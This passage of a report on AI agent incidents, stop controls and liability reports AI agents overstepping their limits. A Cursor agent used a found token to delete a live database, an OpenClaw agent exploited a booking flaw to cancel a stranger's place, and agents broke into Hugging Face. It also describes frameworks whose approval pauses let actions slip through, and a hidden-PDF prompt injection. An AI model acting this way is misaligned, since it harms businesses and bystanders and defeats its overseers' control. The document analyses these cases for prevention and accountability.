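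| Step | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harness | New model calls and tool requests | A tool that is already running; anyone using a stolen credential |
| Revoke the agent's access | New requests, once every system applies the revocation | Payments that the payment system has already accepted |
| Hold the payment queue | Accepted payments that haven't reached the bank | Payments that the bank has already made |

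Work passed to another agent is even harder to stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls of several frameworks and protocols. Under A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks, the receiving agent tries to cancel the task, "but success is not guaranteed". A2A also has no command to cancel everything, so operators must list the open tasks and cancel them one at a time. Under the Model Context Protocol, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

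### Stop controls in six frameworks

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether approval pauses, cancellation and timeouts work as an operator would expect in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan used small fixed programs in place of a model, so any failure came from the framework.

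| Control | What an operator would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval pause | No action runs until a person decides | An action running alongside the pause went ahead in all five frameworks that offer approval beforehand |
| Resuming after approval | Finished work isn't repeated | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action; three other frameworks did not |
| Cancellation | The action in progress stops | In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread finished after the cancellation |
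| Timeout | Nothing happens after the deadline | Late actions went through in four frameworks, though CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished |

CrewAI is missing from the first row because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

The most worrying result is that an agent can carry out other actions while it waits for approval. Suppose the invoice agent's model requests two payments in one reply, one of 60,000 euros, which needs approval, and one of 4,000 euros, which doesn't. The clerk sees that the large invoice is a forgery and rejects it, but while the clerk was reading, the harness paid the smaller one, which came from the same forger. In Khan's test of 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval pause ran during it, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

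Khan then connected four real models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks likely to trigger the problem. An action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The count ranged from none of 300 for a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 for GPT-4o, now an old model. These rates don't apply to ordinary products. Khan had put the approval pause and the risky action on parallel branches, so the action always ran during the pause when a model requested both kinds of tool at once. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan didn't write, the models mostly took one consequential action at a time.

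The remedy, as Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggested, is a check outside the agent. When Khan sent every action through a separate gate that held it until someone decided, no actions escaped in the same 1,200 runs. The gate can't hold an action that bypasses it, so the best place for the check is the payment system itself. Tools can also be written to detect a cancellation. In Temporal, an engine for long-running jobs that Khan tested for comparison, a tool that checked in regularly stopped when cancelled, while the same tool without check-ins kept running until it finished.

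A company can test its stop button. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends pressing it at every phase of a task, including while a tool is running, while an approval request is open and while the harness is waiting to retry. The tester then confirms that no new tool or model request starts. Some failures depend on timing, so the test repeats the hardest phases thirty times. One stop test of the harness described in the guide failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause.

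If a stop closed an open approval request, that harness also sent the model a message falsely saying that a person had denied the request, and instructing it not to retry. An invoice agent restarted with that message could leave a genuine invoice unpaid even though no clerk had denied the request.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking software to car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, so a stop button would not have helped.

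In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In an unrelated file, it found a Railway token that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains, but that could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to delete a volume that held the live database.

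Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The backups he could see had disappeared with the volume, and the newest one he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

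Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agrees that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, November 2026) says instead that the agent found an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud. It relies on an interview with the head of a security vendor that had no stated part in the events, so the two companies' own statements are better evidence.

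Crane and Railway do disagree about the backups. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so both were lost together. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway did recover the database, and both sides confirmed this, as Leib (2026) reported on 30 April in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. But nobody could find a backup on Saturday, so the rental firms had no use of one that day.

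They also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Apart from OAuth permissions for third-party apps, the levels Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, not which operations it allows, so a token created to change domains in the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

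| Safeguard | What PocketOS had | What would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An account-wide token in a file the agent could read | A token that could only change domains, or one stored out of the agent's reach |
| Approval | Written rules against destructive commands; no confirmation step in Railway's API | A confirmation from a person before the API deleted a volume |
| Delay | 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, none through its API | The same 48 hours for both |
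| Backup | Recent copies that disappeared with the volume | A recent copy under a separate account, with a tested way to restore it |
| Record | No warning of what the token could do | An inventory entry based on the token's real access, if someone had acted on it |

The delay would have been the most dependable of these safeguards. Permissions, approvals and inventories work only if someone foresees the danger or reads carefully at the right moment. With a 48-hour delay, Crane would only have had to notice the deletion within that time, and he noticed it within minutes. Railway has since added the delay to its API and now delays the deletion of backups as well.

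Crane published what he calls the agent's written confession, in which it lists the rules it broke and says it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The text confirms that the rules were in the agent's instructions and did not stop it. The text is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, as is any model's explanation of its own behavior.

### Harm to people outside the company

A much smaller case shows how hard it can be to undo an action that affects a stranger. An Australian man named Andrew used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and the open-source harness OpenClaw to book gym classes. When he was fourth on a waiting list, the agent found that the gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place, and it removed the person who was first.

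The reports differ on what Andrew had asked for when the agent made the cancellation. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes a passage from the ABC, the Australian public broadcaster that broke the story. In it, Andrew asks whether the agent could move him to the top, and the agent then tells him what it has done. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent had made the cancellation before he asked. The Australian Signals Directorate concluded in an alert on 11 August 2026 that the agent achieved the requested task in a way that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved.

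Andrew told the agent to put the person back. It couldn't, because the booking system did check identity when someone joined a list, and the person would have had to rejoin at the back. With Andrew's approval, the agent emailed the software provider about the flaw. That was a sensible way to learn from the incident, but The Next Web reports that nobody seems to have told the person who lost the place. Only the gym or its software provider could restore the place, so the email should also have asked them to do so and included the person's user number, which the agent had.

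In July 2026, the OpenAI agents described earlier attacked Hugging Face. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. The intruder was another company's AI system, not a criminal, but Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any break-in. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 agents took part. The public broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

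During those days, Hugging Face could cut off access to its systems but couldn't stop agents running on someone else's computers. OpenAI could stop the agents but didn't know that they had broken in. Any company that runs agents should therefore give outsiders a way to report trouble, and make sure the person who reads those reports can stop an agent.

### A forged invoice at the invoice company

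The invoice agent can't change suppliers' bank details, but a person can. The following example is invented. In late September, a forger takes over a supplier's mailbox and writes that the supplier has a new bank account. On 1 October, a clerk updates the bank details without making the usual phone call. The forger, who can read order numbers in the supplier's mail, then sends an invoice that matches a real order.

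| Time | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 October, 10:12 | The agent pays the forged invoice, 4,620 euros | |
| Monday 12 October, 9:05 | The genuine invoice arrives; the agent finds the order already paid and refers it to a clerk | Detection |
| 9:30 | The clerk phones the supplier on the old number; the supplier doesn't recognise the first invoice or the new account | Detection |
| 9:34 | The head of accounts stops the agent; the clerk asks the bank to recall the payment | Stop |
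| 9:40 | IT revokes the agent's identity, its open task tokens and its payment credentials | Contain |
| 9:45 | The head of accounts holds the payment queue, which contains 11 payments due to leave at noon | Contain |
| 9:55 | IT tries an old credential and the payment system refuses it; the security team copies the logs | Contain |
| 10:30 to 16:00 | The security team searches for other affected payments and finds one of 3,100 euros from 8 October | Contain |
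| Tuesday 13 October | Clerks correct the bank details, release the genuine payments from the queue and process new invoices by hand | Recover |
| Monday 19 October | The agent restarts with a lower limit | Learn |

At 9:34 nobody knows whether the payment came from a changed supplier record, a hidden instruction in a PDF or a stolen credential. Pausing the agent keeps it from making the same mistake again while staff find out. The pause may look unfair to the head of accounts' colleagues in IT, since the agent did what its rules allowed.

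The company stopped the agent four minutes after the phone call but six days after the payment, so faster detection would have helped much more than a faster stop. If a clerk had phoned the supplier on 6 October because the payment was the first since the bank details changed, the company would have avoided the second loss of 3,100 euros and had a better chance of recovering the first.

The team should start its search with the bank statement, looking for every payment to the forger's account under any supplier's name. The agent's own log doesn't show where the money went, because the agent pays "supplier 310" in the audit record shown earlier and never handles an account number. The team then reviews every change of bank details in the past year and asks who phoned the supplier. Finally, it uses the hashes in the "material read" field to find everything the agent took from the hijacked mailbox,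 including notes saved in its memory.

While the agent is stopped, somebody has to do its work. A month has about 22 working days, so 2,000 invoices a month come to about 91 a day. At five minutes each, they take one clerk more than seven and a half hours, a full working day. A company that has moved all its clerks to other jobs will feel pressure to restart the agent before understanding what happened.

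It is easier to resist that pressure if the conditions for restarting are already in writing. Here they might be:

- The team has explained both payments and finished the search.
- A new bank account stays inactive until a second person records a phone call to the supplier.
- The payment system sends any payment to an account less than 30 days old to a clerk.
- In a copy of the system, the team replays the forged invoice and the payment waits for approval.
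- The agent has new credentials, and the old ones still fail.
- For the first two weeks, the agent may pay only up to 1,000 euros per invoice.

None of these steps changes the model. Retraining it to recognise forgeries would not have helped much, because the invoice matched the order and the supplier record was wrong.

### Who must be told, and when

The company should contact the bank first, because the bank may be unable to recover the money once the forger has moved it. It should phone the supplier the same morning to warn that someone else controls the supplier's mailbox. It should also tell the platform operator that day, because the operator holds some of the logs and may delete them on a schedule. If the incident exposed personal data, EU data protection law generally gives the company 72 hours to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Software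 makers have separate deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act, covered earlier.

Laws written for AI add further duties, but few of them fall on a company like this one.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 if someone dies; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies, but has little to cover yet |
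| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer of a frontier model | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the EU AI Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, and that date covers Article 73. But the postponed high-risk rules, covered earlier, don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then providers probably have very little that they must report under Article 73.

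The reporting deadlines in the EU AI Act's *Article 73* are maximums, and a provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely link between its system and the harm. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The 15 days can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits ten days before telling the provider may leave the provider only five. Until it informs the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule shouldn't prevent anyone from pausing an agent, but hurriedly replacing its model could violate it.

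Reports normally go to the national market surveillance authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will receive reports about the systems it supervises, such as those built on the provider's own general-purpose model.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for the incidents developers must report. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The PocketOS deletion and a forged invoice fall well below that threshold. For incidents that qualify, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack.

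Even the Hugging Face break-in apparently "did not meet the threshold", according to a California official quoted by Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI found it far from clear whether the incident met the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois law. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, has since asked for a stricter law.

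New York's deadline is shorter but may start later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor describes the deadline as 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that investigates for three weeks before reaching that conclusion could still report on time. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act's final version on 27 March.

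### How far to trust incident counts

Public databases include only the incidents that somebody chose to make public. The PocketOS case is known because the founder wrote a post that more than 6.8 million people viewed, and the gym case because Andrew spoke to a reporter. The invoice company would tell its bank and its supplier, and its 7,720 euros in forged payments would probably never appear in a public database.

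Some harm goes unreported because nobody notices it. Khan searched public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports of failures like those in the tests. Five were about approval pauses, but none described an action going ahead while a person was deciding, possibly because the people affected never found out. Khan treats the count as a minimum, not a rate. It also can't be used to rank the frameworks, because most of the reports came from LangGraph's trackers, which mainly reflects the size of its user base.

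The entries also depend on press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* lists the PocketOS deletion as one incident with three reports. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) includes a summary that an AI model wrote. Such entries are useful for finding cases, but anyone relying on the details should check them with the people involved, as the story of the AWS key shows.

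A rising count could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people use them or that journalists have become more interested. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many agents are running and what they do, but no public database has that information.

Official reports won't fill the gap soon. The public can't use records requests to get the contents of reports filed under SB 53, according to CalMatters (2025). California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first summary by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that summary lists few incidents or none, the law's high threshold will be at least part of the reason.

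## Divide responsibility among developer, platform operator, deployer and user

After the forged invoices in October, the invoice company's security team, auditor and insurer might all ask who was responsible, and each would mean something different. Responsibility can mean the duty to do a job, such as keeping the supplier list correct. It can also mean the duty to explain what happened (often called accountability) or the legal obligation to pay for a loss (liability).

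The job, the duty to explain and the liability can fall on different parties for the same payment. Suppose the platform operator agreed to store the harness's logs and lost them. The operator failed at its job, but the head of accounts still has to explain the payment to the auditor, and the company bears the loss unless a contract or a court makes someone else pay. A contract can assign jobs and divide liability between the companies that sign it. The duty to explain is harder to hand over, because an auditor examining the company's accounts will question the company.

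### Who controls each part

Whoever controls a part of the agent should mostly be responsible for securing it, because nobody can secure something they can't change. OpenAI divides the work largely according to who runs the harness. The table applies that division to the parts of an agent.

| Part | The deployer runs the agent | A platform operator runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer trains and updates it; the deployer picks from the versions on offer | The developer trains and updates it; the operator usually picks the version |
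| Harness | The deployer | The operator |
| Credentials | The deployer issues, stores and revokes them | The deployer decides what access to grant; the operator protects the credentials it stores |
| Tools | The deployer connects and updates them | The operator offers connections; the deployer chooses which to switch on |
| Approval rules | The deployer writes and enforces them | The deployer writes them; the operator's software enforces many of them |
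| Records | The deployer keeps the harness log and its own systems' logs | The operator keeps the harness log; the deployer keeps its own systems' logs |

Entries where two parties share a job are the risky ones. If the invoice company types its 5,000-euro limit into a web form and the operator's software has to apply it, each party may assume the other has tested the limit. The contract should specify who tests each shared control and who sees the result.

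A deployer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers controls more than the table shows. It can keep one version for as long as it likes, or retrain it. It also takes on work a developer would otherwise do, such as replacing a version that attackers have learned to manipulate.

### Owners inside the deployer

A clerk who notices a problem with an agent needs to know whom to phone, so it isn't enough to say that the company is responsible. In *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI*, a May 2026 post reprinted by the business magazine New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that before connecting an agent to real systems or data, organisations should settle who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. In an invented example, the invoice company might choose these people.

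| Job | Person | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Own the agent | Head of accounts | Decides what the agent is for and explains its results |
| Approve its access | Security manager | Gains nothing from faster payments |
| Watch it | A clerk who doesn't approve its payments | Isn't checking their own decisions |
| Review incidents | Internal auditor | Had no part in setting the agent up |
| Stop it | Head of accounts, any clerk on duty, the IT engineer on call | Somebody is always available |

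A small company may have to give one person several of these jobs. The two most worth separating are owning the agent and approving its access, because the owner is usually the person asking for more access.

The NCSC adds that these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene if necessary." If the head of accounts earns a bonus for paying suppliers on time, they have a financial incentive not to stop the agent. The company could leave days when the agent was paused for safety reasons out of the bonus calculation.

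The names belong in a written policy, along with deputies to cover holidays. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that such policies also define legal accountability and who owns the risk. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, further advice that the NCSC published in August includes an emergency shutdown and measures that tie each action to a particular system or user. That advice is interim while the NCSC develops formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

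### Should the deployer answer for a model it can't repair?

OpenAI writes that the person or organisation that deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome." The NCSC similarly writes in its post that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy a system, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences of its operation, even when the system took the action.

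OpenAI has an interest in this position, since it sells models and would presumably prefer its customers to answer for what the models do. The NCSC has no such interest, but its post covers who must decide, supervise and explain, and doesn't discuss who should compensate whom. It therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a deployer should bear the cost of someone else's faulty model.

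The obvious objection is that the deployer cannot inspect or repair the model. The head of accounts can't find out what changed in training or undo it. Making the invoice company pay for such a fault seems unfair, and it gives the developer, the only party able to fix the fault, less reason to do so.

The deployer can often contain a fault that it can't repair. Unlike the developer, the invoice company knows that its agent can pay suppliers and what a wrong payment would cost, and it chose to connect the payment system. If a model sometimes misreads an amount, the company can add a few lines of code to compare the invoice with the order before any payment is made. The NCSC goes further and considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions.

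This reply is convincing for payments, because the company can easily check a number. It is weaker for work that depends on the model's judgment, such as summarising a 90-page contract, where the only thorough check is for a person to read the contract too. A company that did this every time would have little use for the agent. OpenAI also does not leave everything to the deployer, since a platform is still responsible for the credentials it stores. The next section discusses whether developers should bear more of the liability as agents improve.

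### What the terms of service promise and exclude

A deployer that has to compensate an outsider, or has lost its own money, may be able to recover some of it from a supplier. The contract usually decides how much. Contracts for business software commonly supply the service "as is", exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's total liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. AI developers' terms typically also leave it to the customer to check the model's output before relying on it. Terms differ and change often, so the invoice company has to read its own, looking for four things in particular:

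- **The promise.** A guarantee that the service will be available 99.9% of the time is useful when the agent is down, but doesn't cover an agent that is running and pays the wrong invoice.
- **The indemnity.** This is a promise to cover certain claims by outsiders. In AI contracts it often concerns copyright, which is no help with a forged invoice.
- **Changes and records.** Besides the notice of changes recommended earlier, the company needs a right to the logs for long enough to investigate.
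- **The cap.** It may be far below what the agent could lose.

Suppose the company pays the platform operator 300 euros a month, and the contract caps liability at twelve months' fees. The company could then recover at most 3,600 euros. Its agent may pay out up to 200,000 euros a day, so the contract would leave 196,400 euros uncovered on the worst possible day. The liability cap is worth comparing with the daily limit before launch, because the company can lower the daily limit itself, while a large operator may refuse to raise the cap.

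A company that rents a finished agent may also have no contract with the model's developer. It would then claim against the platform operator, which would have to recover what it could from the developer under their own contract, probably subject to another cap.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mainly assigns duties and leaves most questions of compensation to other laws. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system (or has one developed) and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system. For a rented invoice agent, the platform operator would normally be the provider of the system, and the developer would be the provider of the underlying model.

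The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems and, as described earlier, don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. As adopted in 2024, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer of a high-risk system to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
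- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

The oversight duty would rule out assigning oversight to a junior clerk who isn't allowed to refuse a payment. The logging duties covered earlier also apply.

Annex III lists eight high-risk areas, including employment, education and access to essential services, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. A system used in one of these areas isn't necessarily high-risk, because the list specifies particular uses, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* sets out the financial uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance,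 but not paying suppliers.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

The invoice company could still end up with a high-risk system without buying a new one. Suppose it lets private customers pay by instalments and starts using the invoice agent, which already reads payment histories, to judge who is likely to pay. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a listed use, so giving the agent that purpose would probably make the company the provider of a high-risk system.

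The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, treats a deployer as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The deployer then takes on a provider's duties, such as showing through a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements.

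The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it has to help. Since the July amendments, this help expressly includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing.

However, the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The invoice company should check the operator's terms for such a restriction before it starts scoring customers. If there is one and the company goes ahead, it would have to meet a provider's duties for a system it didn't build, with no right under this article to the documentation.

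Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components, specifying what information and technical access they will give the provider. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification and how responsibilities divide along the supply chain. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that draft guidelines on classification cover agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company might therefore be unable to avoid the rules by splitting credit checks among three agents.

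Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, retraining a general-purpose model does not always make a company its provider. For smaller changes, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure that the modified model complies.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable to pay compensation for damage caused by defective products, even if the injured person can't show that anyone was careless. It expressly counts software as a product and covers products first supplied from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* mentions a recent correction to the start date, so some summaries give a date that is off by one day.

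This has been the main EU no-fault regime for harm from AI since the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn in early 2025, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). It would not help the invoice company, because only people, not companies, can have a claim of their own. The damage must also be death or injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data, excluding property and data used only for business.

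The cases from the previous section show how narrow this is. A European company that lost its booking database as PocketOS did would have no claim, because the data was for professional use. The person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list would also have no claim, because that isn't a listed type of damage. A parent whose home agent deleted ten years of family photos might have a claim.

Suppose the photo agent was safe when the parent bought it in January 2027, and an update in June caused the deletion. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, such as:

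- software, including an update or upgrade;
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe;
- a connected service without which the product can't perform one of its functions;
- a substantial modification.

A manufacturer has this control if, among other things, it can supply updates. It could therefore be liable for the June update, or for failing to issue an update the agent needed to stay safe. The directive doesn't require every improvement, and a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists.

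An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If a prompt injection exploited a defect in the photo agent, the parent could still claim the whole loss from the manufacturer. The parent's own fault, such as switching off the agent's permission checks, can reduce the claim. It is uncertain whether a weakness to prompt injection is a defect. That depends on the safety a person is entitled to expect, and everyone in the industry knows that models have this weakness. Because it is so well known, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

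The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer could therefore lose a case it might have won if it deleted its logs too early.

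More than one company can be liable for the same agent. Whoever makes the finished agent is its manufacturer, and the developer of a defective model inside it can also be liable. If both are liable, the parent can claim the full sum from either, and the two companies divide it between themselves. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished agent or from the manufacturer's instructions. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. None of these companies can limit by contract what they owe the injured person, so a cap like the invoice company's wouldn't affect the parent's claim.

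An agent launched in spring 2026 falls under the old EU product liability rules at first. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update made after the new rules start to apply may bring an older product under them. This could matter for an agent that gets a new model every few months.

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and some will be late. According to the Wolf Theiss tracker, Croatia has finished. Austria published a draft in October but hadn't sent a bill to parliament, and Bulgaria's draft hadn't reached parliament by 27 November. Austria's draft expressly covers software that customers use over the internet, so an agent in a web browser could fall under these liability rules even though the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover it.

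### California's AB 316

California has dealt with a narrower problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen a harm and deserves blame for it. Both questions are hard to answer when neither the developer nor the deployer could predict how a system would behave, so a defendant might argue that the AI acted by itself and that no person or company was responsible.

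California's AB 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This wording could cover all four parties in the invoice example. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

The rule doesn't make any of them automatically liable, and JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* fairly describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted." The person suing still has to prove a case, and the defendant can still dispute the cause of the harm or argue that nobody could have foreseen it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a defendant may also present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the gym case had happened in California and led to a lawsuit, Andrew couldn't have defended himself by saying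 that the agent acted autonomously. He could have argued that he had no reason to expect it to remove a stranger, and that the booking system should have checked who was cancelling.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on this question is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which involved a small sum. In November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the decision, the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Airline staff later said that Air Canada didn't allow this.

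Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*). He called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

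The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care but hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

The Moffatt ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The case was about wrong information, not an action such as a payment or a deletion, though the reasoning would extend naturally to an invoice agent that emails a supplier the wrong payment date. The ruling doesn't settle how a deployer, a platform operator and a developer should share a loss, because Moffatt claimed only against the airline.

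When arguing about who is liable for an AI agent's actions, lawyers mostly have to rely on older rules about people. *Agentic AI*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Mallesons, explains that a company generally isn't liable when a human agent acts outside both the authority it gave and the authority it appeared to give, or when an employee goes off "on a frolic of their own". An AI agent is neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense, so a deployer may not be able to use these defences when one goes far beyond its task. Mallesons treats an AI agent as one of the company's IT systems, and advises organisations to assume they will be liable for what their agents do.

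That is cautious advice from a firm with clients to protect. When Mallesons wrote it, the firm knew of no Australian case about liability for an AI agent. The law on contracts made by agents is especially unsettled. If the invoice agent had renewed the document-signing subscription, the company could argue that it never intended to agree, but the vendor could reply that an order from the company's own account looked genuine, so the company might not be able to cancel.

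Mallesons expects courts in negligence cases to look at the safeguards and the amount of human oversight. Test reports and access reviews could therefore help a deployer show that it took reasonable care.

### Insurance

Insurance can cover what a company can't recover from anyone else, but ordinary policies may not fit an agent's mistakes. Their wording varies, and an agent can fall between two of them:

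- A crime policy covers stolen money. Its cover for fraud by deception may require the thief to have deceived an employee, and an agent isn't one.
- A cyber policy covers break-ins and data breaches. It may require unauthorised access, but the invoice agent pays with a valid credential.
- A liability policy covers claims by outsiders, and so wouldn't replace the company's own lost money.

Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related claims from general policies, while others sell separate cover for AI. The invoice company should describe a specific event to its insurer, such as an agent paying a forged invoice of 4,620 euros without anyone's approval, and ask for a written answer on whether the policy would pay. It should also ask about the excess, the part of each loss that the customer pays. If the excess were 5,000 euros, the insurer would pay nothing for this invoice.

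### One forged invoice, four causes

Suppose a sole trader on a company's supplier list delivers toner worth 462 euros, then sends an invoice for 4,620 euros with a forged copy of the order attached. Ordinary code checks that the trader has an open order, but only the model compares the amounts. The agent pays the invoice, and the trader disappears. The trader owes the company 4,158 euros but can't be found, so the company wants to know whether anyone else will pay.

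| Cause | What happened | Who would probably bear the loss | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fault | A new model version takes the amount from the forged copy and ignores the database | The company, unless its contract promises accuracy | Model version; the database's reply; the proposed payment; repeat tests of both versions |
| Platform failure | The model refers the invoice to a clerk, who rejects it, but the harness pays anyway | The platform operator, up to its cap | The time of the rejection; the harness log; the later payment |
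| Over-broad permission | The agent can edit orders, and a hidden line in the PDF leads it to change 462 to 4,620 | The company | Who granted the access and when; the order database's change log; the PDF |
| Careless instruction | A clerk tells the agent to pay whatever this trader sends and not to compare amounts | The company | The clerk's message; the rules on what clerks may change |

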